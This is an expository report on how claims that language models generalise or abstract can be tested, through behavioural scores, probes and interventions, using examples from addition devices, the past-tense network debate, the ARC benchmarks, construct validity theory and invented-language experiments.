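# Abstraction and generalisation in language models as observed behaviour and as internal mechanism

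## What it means to say that a language model generalises or abstracts

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Nearly all current models use a network design called the Transformer. Most of them learn by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). A training procedure compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. These adjustments set the weights without anyone writing in the rules of grammar or arithmetic.

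When a language model completes a sentence or solves a sum that its training text never contained, people say that it has generalised, or that it has picked up the abstract pattern. They can mean that its outputs are right on new cases, or that something inside the network represents the general pattern and produces those outputs. Anyone can check the outputs by asking the model questions, but a good score alone is not enough evidence for a claim about what happens inside the network.

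In this report, *behaviour* means what a model outputs for given inputs, including its written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to words. *Mechanism* means the internal representations and operations that produce that behaviour.

- *Behavioural generalisation* is correct output on cases that differ from the training cases in a stated way.
- *Behavioural abstraction* is treating cases alike when they share a relation but differ on the surface, as the outputs show.
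- *Internal abstraction* is an internal state that stands for the shared relation and has a causal part in producing the output.

### An addition table and an addition procedure

Two devices could add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. The first stores all 10,000 sums in a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. To add 47 and 38, it goes to row 47, column 38, and returns the entry, 85. The second uses the column addition that schools teach. It adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so it also returns 85. The second device still has to store some sums, but only the 100 sums of single digits.

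The devices give the same answers to all 10,000 sums. They differ on 100 + 1, because the table has no row for it and column addition gives 101.

Suppose the table is missing 1,000 of its entries, chosen at random. A tester who asks only about the other 9,000 sums sees no difference between the devices. On the missing 1,000, the table returns nothing, while column addition is right every time. Researchers keep some cases out of a model's training so that they can use these held-out cases to detect a system that has only stored its answers.

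However, they expose only that system. The incomplete table could be given an extra instruction to look up the reversed sum when an entry is missing, such as 38 + 47 for 47 + 38. Random deletion leaves about nine in ten of the reversed entries in place, so the table would now answer roughly 890 of the 1,000 held-out sums correctly. This is behavioural generalisation by the definition above. It relies on one general fact about addition, that order does not matter, and the table still fails at 100 + 1.

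Once the table is full, it gives the same answer as column addition for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, so no score computed from those answers can distinguish the two. A longer or harder test does not help, because each of its questions is one of the same 10,000. The tester can tell the table from column addition only by using numbers outside that range or by examining how the device works inside.

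Testing addition outside a lookup table's range can expose that table, but a larger one could still pass. A table of sums for the numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and gets 100 + 1 right, but fails at 1,000 + 1. For any finite list of questions, some table would pass. The philosopher Ned Block took this point to its limit by imagining a machine that holds whole conversations using stored replies. In practice, a complete table for numbers of up to twenty digits would need 10<sup>40</sup> entries, which no machine could store, so success on a random sample of such sums is evidence against a complete table. This inference depends on the limits of storage as well as on the answers.

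A more direct test is an *intervention*, which changes a device's internal state and observes the effect on its output. In column addition, the carried 1 represents a relation between the units digits, namely that they add up to ten or more. This holds in 4,500 of the 10,000 sums, including 47 + 38 and 16 + 27. If an experimenter forces the carry from the units column to 0, the device gives 75 for 47 + 38, and all 4,500 answers are ten too low. The table has no such state, so overwriting its entry for 47 + 38 changes only that answer. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two devices even if their normal answers never differ. It also shows that the carry is an internal abstraction, though a narrow one, since it represents reaching ten and not addition as a whole.

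Behavioural abstraction is easier to achieve. A device shows it by returning 85 for "47 + 38", "forty-seven plus thirty-eight" and "38 more than 47". Column addition can do this if an earlier step converts the words into digits. A lookup table can do it with the same earlier step or with a separate entry for each wording.

What does it take for an internal state to "stand for" something? Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes up this question because the dispute over language models has the shape of the example: does their behaviour come partly from internal representations, or wholly from memorisation and a look-up of stored material with some randomness added? Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient. The state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the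 feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Information here has its mathematical sense. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) measures how uncertain the value of R is, and H(R | z) how uncertain it remains once z is known. If all 10,000 sums are equally likely, the carry equals 1 in 45 per cent of cases, which gives H(R) of about 0.99 bits. Knowing whether the units digits reach ten settles the carry completely, so H(R | z) is zero and the carry holds the full 0.99 bits.

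Information alone is too weak a requirement, because the table also meets it. If a stored sum ends in 9, the units column cannot have produced a carry, because no two digits add up to 19. The entries therefore hold some information about carrying, but the look-up does not depend on it. Yetman's conditions on use and causal role exclude such cases. They also exclude the loose use of "representation" in machine learning for anything that lies between input and output.

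### Functions, algorithms and levels of analysis

In mathematics, this is the distinction between a *function*, which pairs each input with an output, and an *algorithm*, a series of steps that computes the function. For numbers from 0 to 99, the full table of sums and column addition compute the same function by different algorithms. Counting on, which finds 47 + 38 by starting at 47 and adding one 38 times, is a third algorithm for it. Counting on and column addition also give the same answer for every sum outside that range, such as 100 + 1, so no list of questions and answers can tell them apart. A test outside the range can rule out the table but still leave open which general procedure produced the answers.

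In 1982 David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The *computational* level is what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The *implementational* level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the second device, the computation is the sum of two numbers, the algorithm is column addition over decimal digits, and the implementation might be a pencil or a set of transistors. Marr also observed, in a passage that Yetman quotes, that several algorithms can often work on the same representation, some more efficient or more robust than others. Finding decimal digits inside a device therefore doesn't show which algorithm it uses to add.

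Claims about internal abstraction in language models belong at Marr's algorithmic level. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give a reason for leaving out the physical implementation. If the definition of a capacity included the physical material, a silicon system could never share a capacity with a brain, and the definition would settle by itself a question that should be empirical.

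Marr's levels are ways of describing a system, and they do not sort the evidence that an investigator might collect about it. For that purpose van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use a similar but not identical division. Behavioural evidence comes from scoring answers while treating the model as a black box. Representational evidence concerns what information the model's internal activity encodes, and usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property off that activity. Mechanistic evidence concerns whether the model uses the information, and comes from interventions. With the adding device, an investigator would score the sums, then try to read off the carry, then alter the carry and see whether the answer moves. (The formal account of when a simple algorithm matches a network under such changes goes by the name of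 *causal abstraction*, which is a different thing from a model's own ability to abstract.)

The textbook warns that a network may not use information that a probe can read. It also surveys the evidence on several capacities claimed for language models, including linguistic understanding and models of the world, and finds that the evidence for each is mostly behavioural. One reason is that intervening requires access to the weights, which restricts most outside research to small models and narrow tasks.

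### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists have made a related distinction since Noam Chomsky introduced the terms *competence* and *performance*. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows, the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a capacity, and performance as what the system does when prompted to express that knowledge. A test that only counts errors can't separate a slip from a lack of knowledge. It would record an error both for a native English speaker who knows the verb but says "I swimmed yesterday" and for an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

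Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without referring to knowledge, which answers the possible objection that machines do not know anything. Performance is the degree to which behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Performance can be better or worse than competence would suggest. A student who cheats passes without competence, and a well-prepared student may fail out of nerves. Similarly, if the column-addition device has a display that shows only the last two digits, it gets 4,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, because those sums come to 100 or more and the display cuts off their first digit. The device scores 50.5 per cent and the full table scores 100, so a tester who goes by the score alone will prefer the table, even though it cannot add 100 and 1.

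Tests can conceal a language model's competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on English grammar in which Hu and Frank asked a model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities gave different and often better results, because it did not also require the model to judge grammar explicitly. Limits on computation can also conceal competence, since a model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

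Their third case is closely related to the addition example. Nanda and colleagues trained a small Transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network formed a general procedure for the task, but the answers it had memorised earlier kept lowering its score on unseen sums until later training removed those answers. For a time, then, the network contained something like both the table and the procedure, so it would be a mistake to ask whether it had memorised or generalised as if only one were possible.

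Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers usually apply the distinction to language models to discount successes and seldom to excuse failures, though this is their impression of the field and not a count. Excusing failures also carries a risk, because with enough excuses any system could pass for competent. Firestone shows that psychologists deal with this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they reveal this knowledge in a test that requires no control of the hands, by staring longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. Removing the obstacle can also confirm that a capacity is missing. The chimpanzee Nim's vocal tract might have explained a failure to speak, but after years of teaching in sign language he still had not acquired its syntax. The same check works on the adding device, whose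 score rises to 100 per cent with a wider display.

Under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, different mechanisms can give the same competence, although Firestone's phrase about internal rules and states encourages readers to equate the two. Column addition and counting on, for example, are different mechanisms that both give competence at addition. A network that adds by a third method, unlike anything people do, would also have that competence, provided the method is general. Millière and Rathkopf call the refusal to accept this *mechanistic chauvinism*. They deny that a giant look-up table is competent at addition because it could not deal with new cases. That reason concerns what the table would do, and its mechanism explains why. A claim of competence therefore has to name its task. A full table has all the capacity required to add numbers from 0 to 99, but not the capacity required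 for addition in general.

An internal abstraction does not guarantee competence either. Yetman gives the example of a traveller who uses a map but consistently holds it the wrong way round, and so reliably gets lost. Similarly, a device that subtracted the carry instead of adding it would reliably get sums with carries wrong.

### The past-tense network

The question of whether rule-like behaviour requires an internal rule is older than language models. Chomsky argued that people can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences only because they apply unconscious grammatical rules. Experiments with children seemed to support him. In 1958 Jean Berko found that children who heard an invented verb such as *rick* tended to give *ricked* as its past tense. The children could not have memorised this form, so Berko took their answers as evidence that children know a rule.

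*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described a small network that produced much of the same behaviour. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's base form and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in neighbouring sounds. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all the connection strengths started at zero. Each output unit also had a threshold, the level of input above which it was more likely to be on than off. When an output unit was off but should have been on, training strengthened its connections from the active input units and lowered its threshold. When it was on but should have been off, training did the opposite.

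Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through the list, it had learned them fairly well. They then added 410 more verbs, most of them regular, and ran through the whole set another 190 times. Soon after, the network began to favour regular endings on irregular verbs that it had previously got right, much as children who once said *came* start to say *comed*. The correct forms returned with further training.

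For the final test, Rumelhart and McClelland stopped adjusting the connections and gave the network 86 verbs it had never processed. Its clear responses included the correct past tense for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and it gave no clear response for six others. It also produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, alongside the regular *weeped* and *clinged*. Some errors were odd, such as *squawked* for *squat*, and *membled* as well as *mailed* for *mail*. This is behavioural generalisation to new verbs, with mistakes that simply adding *-ed* would not produce. Rumelhart and McClelland noted that children are not perfect at this either, and that those in Berko's study gave the regular form for her invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time.

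Rumelhart and McClelland explained their view with a honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular cells, but the cells form because balls of wax press against one another, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the process. They also rejected the idea that the network was a list of memorised pairs, because all the verbs share the same connections. Similar verbs therefore reinforce one another, and their common pattern carries over to a new verb that resembles them. Such a network is neither the table nor the procedure of the addition example.

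Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*. They granted that no unit or connection in the network corresponded to a rule, but thought this meant little by itself. The circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems shows no rules either, yet the computer runs a program that describes exactly what it does. In Marr's terms, they argued that a rule could be absent at the level of units and connections but present at the level of the algorithm. For them the issue was whether rules are real parts of the mechanism or only a convenient summary of behaviour. They argued that rules are real in people, and that the network failed as an account of people because it could not represent some words and could learn rules that no human language has.

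The two accounts predict different behaviour in some cases. A symbolic rule, as McClelland and Patterson define it, applies to every verb stem in the same way, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency. They argue that such a rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech, whereas learning in a network should be gradual and sensitive to sound and meaning. They report that the observations match the network, which McClelland had helped to build. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won the debate. The argument was mostly about children, whose internal mechanism nobody could inspect. Every connection in the network could be examined, yet Pinker and Prince mention researchers who maintained that it, too, contained rules.

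## Stating the claim as behaviour and why evaluations usually stop there

Rumelhart and McClelland could test their network on new verbs without first settling whether it contained rules. They chose an ability to test, forming the past tense of English verbs, and specified that every test verb would be new to the network. They then held those verbs out of training, scored the network's answers, and drew a conclusion about how it treats unfamiliar verbs. Evaluations of language models follow the same five steps.

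The name of an ability should be specific enough to settle which questions belong in the test and which answers count as right, as "adds two whole numbers" is. If the name is "understands arithmetic", testers could choose quite different questions and all claim to be testing it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain what a score supports. If a benchmark (a standard test that lets researchers compare models) has n questions, a model's *empirical error* on it is

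R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the difference between them. In the simplest case ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so 40 wrong answers to 1,000 questions give an error of 0.04. The researcher wants to know the *expected error*, the average over all the questions that could have come from the same source. The empirical error is a good estimate of it on three conditions. The model must not have learned from the test questions, the questions must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 questions and an error of 4 per cent, chance will usually move the result by no more than about 1.2 percentage points.

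Under those conditions, the score supports a claim about performance on further questions from the same source. Claims about questions from elsewhere, or about the broader ability that the benchmark's name suggests, need extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting images into predefined categories. Researchers need one argument to infer performance on other image collections from an ImageNet score, and another to infer performance on image classification in general.

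### How the test cases differ from the training cases

For decades, researchers in natural language processing tested models on a random part of their data that they had set aside, so the test cases were new but came from the same source as the training cases. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) collect many examples of models that did very well on such tests but failed on longer sentences, other kinds of text or new combinations of familiar words. They reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments on generalisation and found little agreement about what the word should mean.

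Their taxonomy sorts experiments by motive, the type of generalisation, the kind of shift between training and test data, the source of that shift, and the stage of training at which it occurs. The types of generalisation include recombining known elements, handling new grammatical forms, and moving to another task, language or subject area. Another type, robustness, means finding a solution that does not depend on accidental patterns in the training data.

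To define the kinds of shift, Hupkes and colleagues split the probability of meeting an input x with the output y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

The factor p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each output is to be correct for that input. Either can change between training and testing. The table applies their definitions to a model trained on sums of two-digit numbers.

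| Kind of shift | Inputs | Right output for a given input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Other two-digit sums |
| Covariate | Different | Same | Three-digit sums |
| Label | Same | Different | Two-digit sums in minutes past the hour, where 47 + 38 is 25 |
| Full | Different | Different | Three-digit sums in minutes past the hour |
| Assumed | Not checked | Not checked | Sums that the tester expects to be new |

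Most of the experiments in the review concern covariate shift, where the task stays the same and only the cases change. Label shift, where the same input needs a different answer, is hard to test directly because the input doesn't show that the task has changed. For example, "It doesn't run" is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. Researchers often add the missing information to the input, such as the type of product or a description of the task.

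Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 held-out two-digit sums correctly but only 610 of 1,000 three-digit sums. Its accuracy is 96 per cent on familiar cases and 61 per cent on shifted ones, a gap of 35 points, with a margin for chance of about 3 points either way. Longer sums offer more opportunities for a slip, which could explain some of the gap. If slips were independent and equally likely in every column, 96 per cent accuracy on two columns would mean about 98 per cent on each, and about 94 per cent on three. Length would then explain only 2 of the 35 points. The other 33 suggest that the model's method depends in some way on the numbers having two digits.

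A single average could hide the model's lower accuracy on three-digit sums. If 95 per cent of the test consisted of two-digit sums and the rest were three-digit sums, the overall score would still be about 94 per cent. A usable claim therefore includes both scores and the change in number length, for example that the model's accuracy is 96 per cent when adding new two-digit numbers and 61 per cent when adding three-digit numbers.

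The tester can only describe the shift this way if they know what the model was trained on. For large language models they often don't, because the training text is enormous and often not public. Hupkes and colleagues label the shift "assumed" when a study claims to test generalisation but does not establish how its test data relate to the training data. They found that the share of such studies had grown over the preceding five years, mostly among those that put questions directly to an already trained model. Even Berko's method of inventing verbs is less reliable for these models. A child has almost certainly never heard the past tense of *rick*, but a model trained on much of the internet may have processed Berko's examples many times.

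### The ARC benchmarks

One response is to write tasks unlike anything a model could have been trained on. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, takes this approach. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), Chollet proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by how well it performs particular tasks. If two systems become equally good at a puzzle, one after five examples and the other after five million, the first ranks higher under his definition, even though their skill scores are equal.

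In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker receives a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, and applies that rule to a new input. A simple rule might be to recolour the largest shape red, wherever it is and whatever its original colour. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 and use ten colours. They contain no words, and the designers meant them to require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. Each task has its own rule, so the answer to one does not help with another. Success is a fairly pure form of behavioural abstraction, because the grids within a task look different and share only the rule.

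The winning program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private test tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. During 2024 the best competition result rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Soon afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored highly on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) cites this result in explaining why the benchmark needed a harder successor. The best models now score close to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

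ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in a task. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. Among commercial systems, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent, and a system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly revised the attempts of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54 per cent at $30 a task. These results date from late 2025 and may not reflect what current models can do.

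By then the foundation had begun to doubt that the tasks were still new to the models. It had kept its test tasks secret, but they resembled the public ones, and a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks for practice. During one test Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That is ARC's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It doesn't show that the model had stored any particular answer. But if the practice tasks cover the same ground densely enough, the covariate shift that the score was supposed to measure has largely gone. (Changing the test items is a way to check for shortcuts of this sort.)

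For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation therefore made its 110 private environments deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The environments are small turn-based games on a grid, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The scoring follows Chollet's definition closely. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for models that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and gets no further scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

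At release, the best model on the official leaderboard, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, both on the same private games. The two scores differ mainly because of the *harness*, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

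The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing like with like gives these scores:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither column is the "true" score. If losing its earlier reasoning merely keeps Astra from showing its competence, the adapter removes that obstacle and gives the better estimate. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future general intelligence should manage without the adapter, and uses the Standard harness to compare companies. Scores from different columns should not be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison that did this, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter against the 7.8 per cent that an earlier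 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories tripled Sol's score.

A harness can also contain help specific to the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around a few public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. Much of that success was due to the people who wrote the harness. This objection applies less to Astra's adapter, because it manages memory and does not supply strategies for the games.

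With the adapter at its maximum setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It also wrote compact notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand of its own, which ARC Prize describes as symbolic models of the games. These notes are written output, so they count as behaviour. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Unlike much of the world, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

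### Why evaluators use the behavioural sense

Obtaining these scores did not require access to Astra's internals, which outsiders do not have. Like many of the strongest models, Astra is available only through a service that accepts and returns text. ARC Prize cannot see even the reasoning that the adapter preserves between moves. Independent evaluators can therefore run only behavioural tests on such models. That is a good reason to run them, but it is irrelevant to whether "abstraction" should be defined as behaviour.

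Evaluations also tend to stop at behaviour because benchmarks are easier to reuse than interventions. An intervention has to be adapted to the particular network under study, while a benchmark works on any model that can take it. Running one can still be expensive, and Astra's 62.7 per cent result cost about $26,000. But it is easy to give the same model another test, as Freiesleben (2026) observes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, whereas psychologists can rarely persuade the same people to take dozens.

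Evaluators also want to compare models with people, which requires a measure that applies to both. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions the same way it counts a model's. Nobody has an equivalent measure for the internal states of a person and a network. The fairness of a behavioural comparison also depends on the test conditions. When Astra could write and run its own programs during the games, ARC Prize declined to compare the results with those of its human players, who had no such tools.

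A score also doesn't settle whether a machine can think. People who disagree about that may still agree that Astra finished a level in 12 actions. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. He defends talk of capabilities because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. But it is hard to stay neutral about whether machines think while using words from human psychology. Readers who learn that a model "reasons" will tend to assume it has the other abilities that go with reasoning in people.

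Finally, most people who use a model want correct results and care little about how it gets them. Practical aims were by far the most common motive for the experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed, ahead of questions about human cognition or about whether a model had learned the task in the intended way. The main objection to the behavioural sense is also practical, because users will ask the model questions that no tester thought of, and they need some reason to expect the answers to be right. A person who has used the full addition table for a year without an error would still be wrong to trust it with 100 + 1, and would realise this if they knew how it worked.

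### What would show that a test measures abstraction

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, since they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They call such an attribute a *construct*, and a test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the construct it is said to measure. Two accounts of how to establish construct validity are especially relevant to behavioural claims.

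Michael Kane's account is *argument-based*. It treats validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a score, and not of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the structure as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the set of scores for the models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions that it needs, gathers evidence for and against each of them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence will bear.

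Take the conclusion that Astra is capable of abstraction, with ARC-AGI-3 as the evidence. It needs at least these assumptions:

- Astra had not practised on similar games.
- A player can't win efficiently without working out the rules.
- The harness does not supply the rules.
- Games of this type are a fair sample of the situations that call for abstraction.

The evidence for the second is good. The designers wanted random play to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except in some easy opening levels, and the scoring penalises trial and error. The third is also plausible, for the reason given above. The first is harder to establish because, although the games are new, outsiders can't compare them with everything in Astra's training data. The fourth is doubtful, since every game takes place on a small grid with fixed rules. Kane's procedure would therefore narrow the conclusion to roughly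 the following claim, which is still substantial and does not need the word "abstraction": with OpenAI's memory features, Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar grid games, usually in fewer actions than a typical human player.

The *nomological* account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl put forward in 1955, identifies a construct by its place in a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. A test is valid to the extent that its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts. In Freiesleben's example, a leading theory of human abilities connects reasoning to neighbouring abilities, such as working memory, and to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, none of which is reasoning by itself.

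An evaluator who followed Cronbach and Meehl would have to draw up such a network for abstraction before writing any test. It might predict that models which do well on ARC grids also do well on verbal analogies and on inflecting invented words, and that these scores correlate more strongly with each other than with factual recall. The evaluator would then test many models on all of these tasks. If ARC scores rose only with practice on grids, and analogy scores did not rise with them, ARC would have failed as a measure of abstraction, however hard its tasks were. Widening the range of grid tasks, as ConceptARC does by grouping ARC-style tasks by concept, would cover more of the construct but still leave out everything that isn't a grid.

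On Kane's argument-based account, a single benchmark can support a modest claim if the evaluator defends each assumption. On Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, nobody can call a benchmark a measure of abstraction until its scores fit with those of other tests. Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models because the argument-based one gives little help in saying what abstraction is. He does not think the accounts exclude each other, and notes that Kane himself regarded nomological networks as necessary for theoretical constructs. A weakness of the nomological account is that the available networks describe people. Freiesleben would still start from them, so that words like "abstraction" keep their ordinary meaning, and revise the networks if abilities turn out to correlate differently in models.

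Neither account requires an evaluator to look inside the model. A third account, which Denny Borsboom has defended since 2004, comes closer to requiring it. Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Applied to abstraction, that is a claim about mechanism. Freiesleben considers this standard too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers or recalling where a landmark is. Without it, however, systems with quite different mechanisms can satisfy a nomological network equally well, as long as their scores follow the same pattern.

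### A behavioural argument from invented languages

Some researchers use behavioural evidence to support a conclusion about what happens inside the model. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) argues against the view that everything a language model does comes from surface statistics, such as which words tend to occur near which others. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others, but Zimmerman and colleagues test a strong version of the idea that they do not attribute to Bender and her co-authors. They describe an invented language in ordinary English, give no examples of it, and ask the model to write in it. Under the language's rules, familiar patterns of English lead away from the right answer.

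The study tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode. All are well behind the best current models. Each model produced 50 outputs for each set of rules.

One group of tasks checks whether models merely repeat odd material from the prompt. The researchers asked for an ordinary English story, then for an ordinary story after a prompt that also listed letter pairs rare in English, and then for a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's median output, after surrounding text was removed, the rare pairs made up 0 per cent of all letter pairs in the first condition, 0.2 per cent in the second and 56.6 per cent in the third. OLMo and the reasoning version of Qwen showed the same order, with 70.7 and 62.9 per cent in the third condition. Llama, the only model not further trained to follow instructions, used hardly any rare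 pairs, and its outputs in the last two conditions were not reliably different. For most of the models, then, seeing the rare pairs in the prompt was not enough to make them use those pairs often. The researchers acknowledge that the contrast can't be attributed solely to what the instructions said to do with the list, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

In another group, the model had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. A second version of the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Every model then produced pairs that were less similar in meaning, as instructed, even though neighbouring verbs in English tend to be related. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly under the stricter rule.

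The translation tasks provide the strongest evidence, because they have answer keys. The model must translate from one invented language into another while following about 15 rules at once. In the first language, *-qw* marks the past tense, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future. In the second, *-jx* marks the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future, so a model that copies *-qw* from a past-tense verb moves the event into the future. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings of characters did, but that baseline is easy to beat, since a model could do so by copying the endings unchanged.

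A harder version prevents that, because the correct answer consists mainly of numbers and punctuation and shares no characters with the prompt. The researchers compared short runs of characters in each output with those in the answer key, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the runs occur in the same proportions. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. In the translation tasks, Qwen with reasoning also matched some answer keys exactly.

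To check whether the models could have been trained on these languages, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in a few unrelated passages. The search can't rule out exposure, particularly for models whose training data are secret, but it makes recall of a stored answer unlikely. In the terms of Hupkes and colleagues, it checks part of what would otherwise be an assumed shift between training and test data.

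Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics are not enough to explain these results, and that "meaning-mediated abstraction" is a better explanation. In this account, the content of the instruction governs the output even where familiar word patterns would lead elsewhere. They also point out that models of this kind score highly on established reasoning tests yet struggle here, and suggest that some of those tests lack construct validity. This is close to a nomological argument, because it relies on a disagreement between two measures that ought to agree.

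The first half of their conclusion is well supported for the models that succeeded. A few exact translations are enough to establish it, because the claim under test was that such behaviour is impossible. The second half holds only if no other explanation is better than abstraction. The experiments rule out explanations that rely on surface patterns alone, but many other mechanisms remain possible. A model could convert the endings by a general operation on tenses, or by treating each line of the instructions as a separate substitution, and the translated sentence would be the same. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that successful outputs do not show how a model represents the rules, and propose to examine internal states in later work.

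## Ruling out memory and shortcuts by changing the test

Zimmerman and colleagues designed their invented languages so that a model relying on familiar English patterns would give wrong answers. Testers can do the same with a test that models already pass. They list the ways a model could have scored well without the ability the test is meant to measure, then write new items on which each of those ways gives a wrong answer but the intended ability still gives the right one.

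Memory is usually the first explanation to rule out. If the training text contained the test questions and their answers, the model may simply reproduce them. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that searching the training text for the questions can miss paraphrases. They also cite evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did much worse on programming-contest problems missing from its training data than its reported score suggested. A model may also respond to a surface cue, such as two sentences sharing the same words, that happens to go with the right answer. Or it may apply a partial rule that works for the test items but not for other cases the ability should cover.

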